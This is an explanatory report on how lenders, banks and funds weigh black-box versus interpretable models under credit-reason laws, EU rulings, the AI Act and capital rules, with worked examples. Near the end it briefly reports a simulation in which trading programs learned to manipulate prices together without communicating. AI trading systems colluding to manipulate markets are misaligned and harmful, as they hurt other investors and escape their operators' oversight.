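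A black-box model doesn't assign separate points to each factor, so the lender needs a substitute, and Shapley values are a natural choice. On a scorecard, a factor's Shapley value equals the applicant's points for that factor minus the comparison group's average, as long as missing inputs are filled in from that group without regard to the applicant's other facts. The commentary allows any method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of the two methods it describes. But a model with interactions has no factor scores to compare the results with, so the commentary does not settle which version of SHAP, if any, would qualify.

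A lender that uses a hybrid model, such as Kanziga and colleagues' scorecard with a boosted correction, bases its decision on the combined score. If it drew its reasons for the decision from the scorecard alone, it could omit a factor that affected the combined score mainly through the correction.

US law therefore lets a lender use any model, as long as it can find true reasons for each refusal. Subtraction is enough to find them with a scorecard, but a lender using a black box has to build and test a method for doing so, which makes the black box more expensive.

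### The withdrawn statements on complex algorithms

The CFPB issued two statements on how these rules apply to AI. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), it said that lenders who base credit decisions on complex algorithms must still give specific reasons. Circular 2023-03 covered the sample forms that many lenders use for refusals, and the use of data not normally found in a credit file. In the passage that Compliance Alliance reproduces, the bureau warned that "overly broad" or vague reasons do not comply. A lender whose model relies on unusual data therefore cannot just tick the nearest item on a standard form.

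The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*. The duty remains, because the circulars only interpreted the Act and Regulation B, which are still in force. The commentary also still requires accurate reasons from any scoring system. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Rescinds Dozens of Regulatory Guidance Documents in Major Regulatory Shift* (2025) reports that the bureau recognised such guidance as generally non-binding and was cutting back its enforcement. A lender that gives careless reasons is therefore less likely to face action from the bureau than before, but applicants can still sue.

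### The right to an explanation in the European Union

The leading European ruling arose after an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month phone contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated the customer's credit as too weak. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) by failing to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". A second Austrian court, which had to enforce that decision, asked the EU's top court what the company had to do in practice.

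In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in case C-203/22 on what a company must tell a customer about an automated credit assessment. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of their personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm alone is not enough. It could be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result.

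This requires more than the US rule. Giving "length of residence" as a reason would probably not be enough, because it does not show how the company used the information. A counterfactual such as "we would have approved you without the missed payment" comes closer, but the lender might also need to describe the procedure in general terms.

The ruling does not prohibit black-box models, but using a transparent model does not automatically satisfy it. A scorecard with 23 inputs is also an algorithm, and most customers given a full printout would struggle to see how it applied to them.

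The ruling also limits secrecy, which matters for commercial credit scores with secret formulas. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. National law cannot exclude access as a rule whenever a trade secret is at stake.

The right applies only if the decision is automated. A lender whose staff really decide for themselves may fall outside it, although the Court held in 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, that a score can itself be the automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. The GDPR may also change, as a separate bill to amend it was still going through the legislative process in July 2026, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

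### Credit scoring under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. Developers must make high-risk systems transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it properly, though the Act does not require a model that people can read. They must also allow for human oversight.

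The EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for companies that use AI, lists credit scoring among the uses this right covers.

The high-risk requirements do not apply to credit models yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027. Credit scoring will be classified as high-risk from the same day, so the Act's right to an explanation probably has little effect on lenders before then, although the GDPR right already applies.

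Private lenders' systems that are in use before December 2027 are exempt from the new requirements unless their design later changes significantly. A bank that launches a boosted-tree model earlier that year might keep it for years without meeting those requirements. Refitting the same kind of model on newer loans may not count as a significant change.

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists missing technical standards as one reason for the delay. Only one standard, on quality management, had come out by then, so lenders cannot yet tell exactly how much transparency a credit model will need. The Act will probably make black-box models more expensive by requiring extra documentation and oversight, but a scorecard that counts as an AI system would have to meet the same requirements.

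### Evidence for a bank's own validators

Validators need to know whether the model's design makes sense, how accurate it is and when it is likely to fail, but they do not need a reason for each refusal.

The main US text on model risk management was a 2011 letter, SR 11-7, until the Federal Reserve and the two other federal bank regulators jointly replaced it on 17 April 2026 with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It is not enforceable, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of models leads to lawbreaking or unsafe practices.

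The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* gives validators a choice of evidence. For some models, they can examine the underlying theory, as they might with an option-pricing formula. For others, it may be more practical to use "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models". Boosted trees have no theory to examine, but a validator could compare them with a scorecard on the same borrowers and look into the cases where their predictions differ. Validators should also compare predictions with outcomes, and keep doing so while the model is in use.

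A bank can therefore justify using a black-box model by showing how it behaves. But the guidance treats complexity as a source of risk, and calls for more rigorous checks on models that are riskier and matter more to the business. It also calls for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are objective and have enough influence to get a model changed. Such experts are harder to find for a neural network than for a scorecard.

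The guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI, which can carry out tasks by itself. A language model that scored loan applications would be excluded, although the bank would still have to decide on suitable controls. TabPFN is probably included when a bank uses it to predict defaults, since it then does the same job as an ordinary credit model. The regulators planned to ask the industry for information on AI models, according to KPMG's *Model Risk Management Revised Interagency Guidance*. They had not yet done so in July 2026, when the consulting firm CRA published *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI*.

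The UK's bank supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority, addresses explainability more directly in its 2023 principles for model risk management. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) reports that the authority defines explainability as how far people can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms. A model that lacks explainability counts as more complex, and banks must understand the model's merits and limitations and tell its users about them. As in the United States, these requirements make black-box models more burdensome to use but don't prohibit them.

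Pérez-Cruz and colleagues find it somewhat ironic that a model nobody can explain is likely to get a high risk rating, so the bank must then meet stricter requirements for understanding it.

### Models bought from a supplier

Even a simple model can be a black box to the bank that buys it, because the supplier may keep the code, data or method secret. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, half of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from third parties.

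A firm that buys a model must still check it. Under the US guidance, a bank should learn about the supplier's design, development data and performance, monitor the results itself, and justify any changes made to suit its own business. Japan's regulator accepts that validators may have to work with the best information available. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates is much stricter and requires banks to treat any supplier's model they do not fully understand as unfit for purpose. Read literally, this rule excludes most large pretrained networks and any scorecard whose workings the supplier keeps secret.

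Some countries also require an independent outside party to validate certain models. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that suppliers may refuse to reveal enough information for this validation, particularly about large language models, which few banks could afford to build themselves.

A lender's duties to customers also apply when it buys a score from another company. US lenders that use a credit score to refuse someone must disclose up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of recent credit inquiries is one of them. They must also give their own reasons for refusing. In the Austrian case, the company that supplied the score had to explain it, even though it was the phone company that had refused the customer.

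### Models that set a bank's capital

Capital is the part of a bank's funding, mostly shareholders' money, that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Large banks can get permission to use their own estimates of risk, including each borrower's probability of default, to calculate how much capital they need. A bank that predicts fewer defaults can hold less capital, so it benefits from a model that underestimates them. Supervisors therefore have a reason to check more than the model's average accuracy.

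In 2001 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, warned that "a 'black box' that is not well understood by bank personnel" gives no confidence in the resulting estimates. Its later Basel III rules withdrew the most advanced modelling options for some kinds of risk. They also set minimums for the estimates used to calculate capital requirements and for the requirements themselves.

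The rules are less strict than the claim, sometimes heard in banking, that supervisors do not allow black boxes in these models. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo has used machine learning to calculate its capital for credit risk. This shows that machine learning is not banned, but it is weaker evidence about black boxes because it does not show how complex the model was. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also cite a 2023 report by the European Banking Authority as a sign that supervisors now recognise such uses. The authority accepted that complex models may perform better but are harder to explain, and listed methods that banks use to explain them, including counterfactuals.

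The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, covers machine learning in the July 2025 revision of its guide to internal models. The ECB asks banks to keep their models adequately explainable and to show that better performance justifies any extra complexity.

Approval can still be difficult to get. The rules require estimates to be "plausible and intuitive", but the Dutch supervisors have pointed out that AI can produce unintuitive results that turn out to be more accurate than a traditional model's. A strict supervisor could reject a model for producing such results. Among the main US and European duties, capital rules come closest to being a barrier. They do not ban any type of model, but a bank must convince a supervisor before it can use one.

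### When the Financial Stability Institute would accept a trade-off

In *Managing explanations*, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues argue that regulators may need to let firms give up some explainability for better performance. The paper was published by the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues write in their own names, so their proposals are not rules.

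They first argue that if supervisors strictly required a firm to show how a model arrived at each result, deep networks might never pass, because too many of their parameters interact. Large language models are even harder to explain, because they choose words partly at random and can give different answers to the same question. Post-hoc methods only partly solve the problem, and there is no agreed test of whether an explanation is correct. A human supervisor may also be unable to follow even a complete record of how a model works.

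Existing rules are also written for models that stay the same between approvals. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues say regulators would need to define what counts as a change when a model updates itself on new data. The same question applies to TabPFN whenever a bank adds rows to its table.

They do not think every use needs the same explanation. These are their examples, as given in Global Relay's *BIS Report says regulatory action on AI model explainability is imperative*:

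| Use | Complexity of model | Explainability needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting emails with a decision tree | Low | Low |
| Customer support chatbot | Low to medium | Low to medium |
| Detecting fraud and money laundering | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Summarising documents | High | Low |
| Approving credit or insurance | High | High |
| Financial forecasting | Low | High |

The conflict is greatest for credit and insurance, where both ratings are high. A bank can tolerate an opaque model for summarising documents because staff can check the summary against the original.

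To use a poorly explained model for something important, a firm would need safeguards that reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level, such as frequent testing, closer monitoring, human oversight and a mechanism to shut the model off. The model would also have to perform significantly better than simpler, more explainable ones, according to a summary by CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking law.

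The second condition could be hard to meet in ordinary lending. A banded logistic regression matched boosted trees on the FICO data, so a black box would have failed the condition there. A black box might have met it on the Taiwanese card records, where XGBoost beat a banded scorecard by 5.6 AUC points.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would be more cautious about using complex models to calculate capital requirements. They suggest supervisors could restrict these models to certain kinds of risk and certain loans, or apply an output floor, which is a minimum based on the regulators' standard formula. Basel III already sets a floor for a bank's total requirement, which will be 72.5% of the standard result once fully phased in.

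Suppose the 72.5% floor applied to one group of loans. The capital requirement for these loans is €100 million under the standard formula, €75 million under a model based on a scorecard, and €60 million under a black box. With the floor, a bank that used the black box would have to hold €72.5 million, so its saving compared with the scorecard would fall from €15 million to €2.5 million.

The floor limits the damage if the black-box model underestimates risk, which makes a full explanation less urgent. It also removes most of the reduction in required capital if the model is right. The bank could still profit by using the better predictions to decide whom to lend to, because the floor applies only to capital.

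## How banks, lenders and funds choose a model

The law rules out few models, so most firms can decide for themselves whether a black box is worth the extra work. Besides accuracy on past data, they have to consider whether staff can use the model, how much it costs, and whether they would notice in time if it went wrong.

### What 20 finance professionals put first

Patricia Evite, Ekaterina Svetlova and Doina Bucur interviewed 20 people between April and November 2025 for *Trade-offs in Financial AI*. Ten worked at five banks, another five at companies that sell AI, and the rest at development banks, consultancies and an electronic-money company. All had at least six months' direct experience with an AI system in finance. They ranked five factors (accuracy, compliance, ease of understanding, cost and speed) and explained their order.

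Most interviewees treated accuracy and compliance as prerequisites. One said a client who got an inaccurate answer would never use the tool again. Another, who certifies AI systems, said a firm "would just not get the approval" for a system with no explainability.

Interviewees sometimes gave a low rank to a factor that mattered to them. Some put compliance near the bottom because they took it for granted, and one ranked accuracy lower because the models their bank allowed were already stable and predictable. The researchers therefore did no statistical analysis of the rankings and used them mainly to start discussion. Some interviewees also said they would accept a somewhat less accurate model if they could explain it, though they still seem to require a minimum level of accuracy.

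Whether anyone adopted a model that met the first two conditions depended on how easy it was to understand. The clearest example came from a developer at a bank in Asia, whose team built a black-box model to choose customers for credit cards. Its inputs included how often people logged in to the bank's app and used cash machines. It was hard to explain why having a personal loan but no credit card counted against a customer.

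The developer showed the business team SHAP plots, but the team was used to regression coefficients and could not follow them. The developer then sorted the inputs by hand into three groups that the team could work with: those whose effect rose with the input, those whose effect fell, and those with a more complicated pattern. According to the developer, the bank's card base grew by 40% and the new cards brought in about $5 million in transactions.

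This is one person's account, and a larger card base is not evidence that the model predicted defaults well. The three groups also greatly simplified the model. A label such as "falls" describes the general trend across customers, so it can be wrong for a particular customer if the inputs interact. But the developer's bank would probably not have used the model without some simplification like this.

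Speed and cost mattered less, unless they made a system unusable. Developers were happy to leave a job running overnight, but a project manager said nobody would use a tool that took an hour to answer. Another interviewee warned that finding counterfactuals for a large model is "a very expensive search".

The sample of 20 interviewees is small and mostly European, so strict EU rules may have made explainability seem more important than it would elsewhere. One AI supplier in a more lightly regulated market said that regulators there rarely asked how a model worked. None of the interviewees worked for a financial supervisor, although two had internal oversight roles. Two interviewees from the same bank said that the ECB and the European Banking Authority do not allow black boxes in decision-making, but the actual rules are less strict.

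The paper calls accuracy, compliance and ease of understanding a trilemma, but it does not claim that a firm can have only two of them, and the interviewees expected all three. "Quant 4.0" does claim that its three properties cannot occur together, but one of them is versatility, which was not among the five factors. Compliance also varies by country, so a model that is acceptable in one may not be in another. The interviews are good evidence about why firms reject models, but they provide little evidence about whether a versatile, accurate and explainable model is possible.

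### Which models firms use and how well they understand them

The most detailed figures on model types come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms that it ran with the Financial Conduct Authority. Boosted trees made up 32% of the AI uses that firms reported. Transformers came second with 10%, followed by a wide range of others, including random forests, single trees and linear models.

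Of the firms already using AI, 81% used some method to explain it. Rankings of inputs were the most common (72%), followed by Shapley values (64%), and more than half of firms used at least three methods. Yet only 34% of firms said they completely understood the AI they used, while 46% said they understood it partly.

The next edition came out in October 2026 and had responses from 196 firms, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). Of these firms, 86% used AI, up from 75% in 2024, although the regulators caution that the two samples are different. Generative AI accounted for 56% of the systems reported, so the share of boosted trees has probably fallen, even if firms run as many of them as before.

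Suppliers now provide 53% of the systems that firms consider most important, up from 35% in 2024. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same survey, adds that only 24% of firms said they had a deep understanding of suppliers' systems. Most firms (81%) relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances. These figures suggest that buying a model is now a bigger obstacle to understanding it than the model's type, but they do not prove that understanding has got worse, because the 2024 and 2026 questions differ.

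These totals also count a tool that summarises emails the same as a model that approves mortgages. In 2024, firms rated 62% of their uses of AI as low importance and only 16% as high. A breakdown by task would be more useful. The EBA's *Risk Assessment Questionnaire* (2026) asked 85 European banks which AI techniques they use for each purpose, but it presents their answers as charts without discussing them.

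### How the choice changes with the task

The table compares five common tasks. The last column gives typical choices, and there are exceptions to all of them.

| Task | Who needs the explanation | What a mistake costs | When outcomes reveal it | Common models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan approval | Applicants, validators | A default, or the loss of a good customer | One or two years, or never for people refused | Scorecards, boosted trees |
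| Capital requirements | Supervisors, validators | Too little capital in a recession | Often not until the recession | Logistic regression |
| Fraud detection | Investigators, customers whose payments are blocked | One stolen payment, or one annoyed customer | Days or weeks | Boosted trees, neural networks |
| Trading signals | Fund managers, their clients | A trading loss | Days for fast strategies, years for slow ones | Linear models, trees, neural networks |
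| Research | The analyst using the answer | A wrong figure in a report | Minutes, if the analyst checks the source | Large language models |

Scorecards suit loan approval because lenders have a legal duty to explain their decisions, and feedback on those decisions is slow and incomplete. Some lenders still use more complex models. Upstart, a US lending platform, uses machine learning and data such as applicants' education and employment history. In 2019 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau reported results from Upstart showing that the company's model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model, at average interest rates 16% lower. The two models used different data as well as different techniques, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement required a black box. A scorecard with the same extra data might have achieved much of it.

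Banks get the weakest feedback on their capital models. A model that underestimates defaults in a recession can look accurate through ten years of economic growth, so supervisors have to judge it partly by whether its structure makes sense. Intesa Sanpaolo's use of machine learning for capital modelling is therefore unusual. According to QA Financial's *BoE sharpens focus on AI governance and testing in financial services*, firms said their own second-line risk teams, which review the risks that business units take, were also still cautious about AI.

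Fraud detection is close to the opposite case. A card company that handles a million payments a day, one in 1,000 of them fraudulent, gets about 1,000 new examples of fraud every day, compared with about 60 defaults in a year for the small lender in the earlier example. The card company can retrain its model often and will soon see if a new version is worse. Fraudsters also change their methods, so a model kept unchanged because it is easy to read may soon be out of date.

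Single mistakes are cheap as well. Suppose an average fraud costs $200 and wrongly blocking a payment costs $10 in staff time and goodwill. Blocking a payment is worthwhile if

p × 200 > (1 − p) × 10

where p is the chance of fraud, so the company should block anything above about 4.8%. At that cut-off, about 19 out of 20 blocked payments would be genuine. The company can live with this if customers can confirm a payment on their phones, and few of them will want to know which inputs caused the alert.

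Neural networks have been used to detect card fraud for more than 30 years. HNC Software, which later merged with FICO, launched its Falcon system in 1992. Falcon gives each payment a score and short codes for the main reasons behind it, which help investigators decide where to look first. One interviewee in *Trade-offs in Financial AI* said investigators may have a target of one to three days to clear a case. A rough explanation that arrives immediately is therefore more useful to them than an exact one that takes an hour.

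A fund that makes thousands of small trades a day can also test a trading signal quickly. With slower signals, it can take years to tell a bad model from bad luck. Man Group, a London investment firm, faced this problem with an early machine-learning system. Bloomberg reported in 2017 that the system did well in simulations, but the firm held it back because its engineers could not explain the trades and clients would want reasons. The firm later tried the system with a small amount of money. By 2015, AI contributed about half the profits of one of Man's largest funds but controlled only a small part of its assets.

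Firms are more cautious about AI agents. In the 2026 UK survey, 80% of firms that answered the detailed questions had deployed agents, but only 2% had given any of them broad autonomy. No more than 9% expected to let agents execute trades, start payments or approve customer outcomes within a year. 凤凰网, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI make trading decisions on its own. They can still use models in trading. Bridgewater, for example, opened a fund in 2024 that relies mainly on machine learning for its decisions.

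In research, the analyst can often check the output without understanding the model. In 2023, Morgan Stanley gave its financial advisers an assistant based on GPT-4 that answers questions using about 100,000 of the bank's research reports and other documents. An adviser who doubts an answer can open the document it came from. The interviewees who worked with such tools defined accuracy as whether the answer came from the source. That check works for facts, but it is less useful when an analyst asks whether a share is cheap, because no document contains the correct answer.

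### Three positions among investors

Investors disagree about whether a fund needs to know why a signal works before trading on it.

Those who insist on an economic reason for a signal mostly worry that it could pass a test by luck. Robert Arnott, Campbell Harvey and Harry Markowitz made this argument in a 2019 article, *A Backtesting Protocol in the Era of Machine Learning*, where they tell researchers to have an economic rationale before they look at the results. Suppose a fund tests 1,000 signals, of which only 20 are real. If the test catches 80% of the real ones and wrongly passes 5% of the others, 16 real signals and 49 false ones will pass, so only about a quarter of the signals that pass will be real. If the fund tests only ideas with a sound rationale, and one in five of those is real, 80% of the signals that pass will be real.

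A rationale also helps a manager judge whether a strategy that loses money has stopped working. Suppose a strategy earns 10% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 10%. If returns follow a bell curve, it will lose money in about 16% of years. If it stops working and its average return falls to zero, it will lose money in half of them. A manager who thought there was a 20% chance that the strategy had stopped working should raise that estimate to only about 44% after a losing year. A manager who knows why the strategy made money can look for better evidence. For example, if it depended on other funds being forced to sell at the end of each quarter, the manager can check whether those funds are still selling.

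The weakness of this position is that a clever researcher can invent a reason for almost any pattern, which is why Arnott and co-authors want researchers to state the reason before they test the pattern. Obvious reasons also attract competitors, and profits from published patterns have tended to shrink.

Other investors will trade a signal they cannot explain, as long as the statistics are strong and the position is small. Renaissance Technologies, one of the most profitable hedge fund firms in history, is the best-known example. In *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), Gregory Zuckerman writes that by 1997 more than half of the signals its researchers were finding made no intuitive sense. The firm still traded many of these signals, reasoning that competitors were less likely to discover patterns with no apparent logic, but it rejected patterns that seemed absurd.

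A stricter test can partly substitute for a rationale. If the fund with 1,000 signals used a test that passed only 0.1% of the false ones instead of 5%, about one false signal would get through. But only about six of the 20 real ones would pass, instead of 16.

Spreading money across many signals does more to protect a fund from bad ones. Suppose a fund trades 50 unrelated signals in equal amounts, each with an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.3. Their combined ratio is 0.3 × √50, or about 2.1. If ten of the signals turn out to be worthless and the fund keeps trading all 50 because it can't tell which ten, the ratio falls only to about 1.7.

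That calculation depends on the signals being unrelated, which is hard to judge if nobody knows why they work. In August 2007, many funds that chose shares by computer lost heavily within a few days because they held similar positions and sold at the same time. Regulators have a similar worry about AI. 凤凰网 describes a simulation by researchers at the Wharton School in which trading programs learned to manipulate prices together without communicating. An explanation of one program's trades might not reveal the manipulation, because it arises from how the programs respond to each other.

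A third group starts with strategies it already understands and uses AI to improve them. AQR built its business on well-known patterns, such as the tendency of cheap shares to do better than expensive ones, and has gradually given machine learning a larger role, including in how it combines these patterns. A fund that works this way can limit the damage from a bad model. For instance, it might let a network raise or lower the weight on cheap shares by up to half. If the network is useless, clients still own roughly the portfolio of cheap shares they were promised.

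This is probably the easiest approach to defend to clients, but it doesn't explain the network's adjustments. If the portfolio beats a simple one, the difference comes from those adjustments, and the manager may understand them no better than Man's engineers understood their system. The limits on the adjustments also cap the profit if the network is right.

### Running two models and other compromises

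Many lenders test a new model, called the challenger, by having it score the same applicants as the existing model, called the champion. The lender uses only the champion to make decisions, so it does not have to explain the challenger's scores to anyone.

Suppose a scorecard is the champion and boosted trees are the challenger, and each would approve 8,000 out of 10,000 applicants:

| | Trees approve | Trees refuse |
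|---|---|---|
| **Scorecard approves** | 7,600 | 400 |
| **Scorecard refuses** | 400 | 1,600 |

The models disagree about only 800 people, so the lender needs to compare only their results. It can see how many of the 400 whom only the scorecard approved default, because they get loans. Suppose 9% do, or 36 people. The lender can't see how the 400 whom only the trees approved would have done. If 5% of them would default, or 20 people, switching to the trees would avoid 16 defaults and save $96,000 at $6,000 each, but if 9% would, switching would save nothing.

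To find out, the lender has to approve some of the second group. A random sample of 100 would produce about five defaults if the true rate is 5%, but chance would typically move that number up or down by two. The lender would need several samples to be confident, and each would cost about $30,000 in defaults, less the interest from borrowers who repay.

The disagreements are useful even if the lender never switches. Staff can look for what the 400 riskier borrowers have in common. If many of them recently opened several accounts at once, the lender can add that to the scorecard. The lender then uses the black box for research, and applicants get their reasons from a model that people can read. This works only when the pattern is simple enough to write down.

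The roles can also be reversed, with a black box making the decisions and a scorecard checking them. When the two scores are far apart, a person reviews the application. A simple model that the bank runs itself is also a fallback if a supplier's model fails or changes. This fallback may become more important. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables Feb 2026* (2026) reports that participants thought switching suppliers could get harder as firms build AI into their main processes.

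Some lenders use a black-box model only to reconsider applicants whom another model has refused. It can approve these applicants but can't overturn an approval, which limits the number of people who could complain about it. Applicants who are still refused have failed both models, however, so an honest list of reasons may need to cover both.

Another compromise is to restrict the black box itself. Equifax, a US credit bureau, sells scores from a neural network in which each input can push the score in only one direction.

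### The order of questions

A firm can save itself a lot of work by asking first the questions that are most likely to rule a model out:

1. Who is entitled to a reason, and can the firm find one that is true? If a black box cannot supply the reasons the law requires, its accuracy doesn't matter.
2. How good is the best transparent model? The firm should build it with as much care as the black box, because it will need this model anyway, as a challenger or a fallback.
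3. What is the difference worth in money? The answer should include the cost of testing, explaining and monitoring the black box for as long as it is in use.
4. How much could the firm lose before it noticed a mistake? With quick feedback and small positions, it can rely more on results. With slow feedback, it needs to understand more in advance.
5. Can the people who will use the model act on its explanations? The cheapest way to find out is to show them some real cases before building the rest of the system.
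6. If the model comes from a supplier, what happens when the supplier changes it or withdraws it?

The small lender could stop at the third question, because the $24,000 a year it would save from two extra AUC points would not pay for one person to check the model. The bank that would save $60 million would probably base its choice on the fourth and fifth questions.
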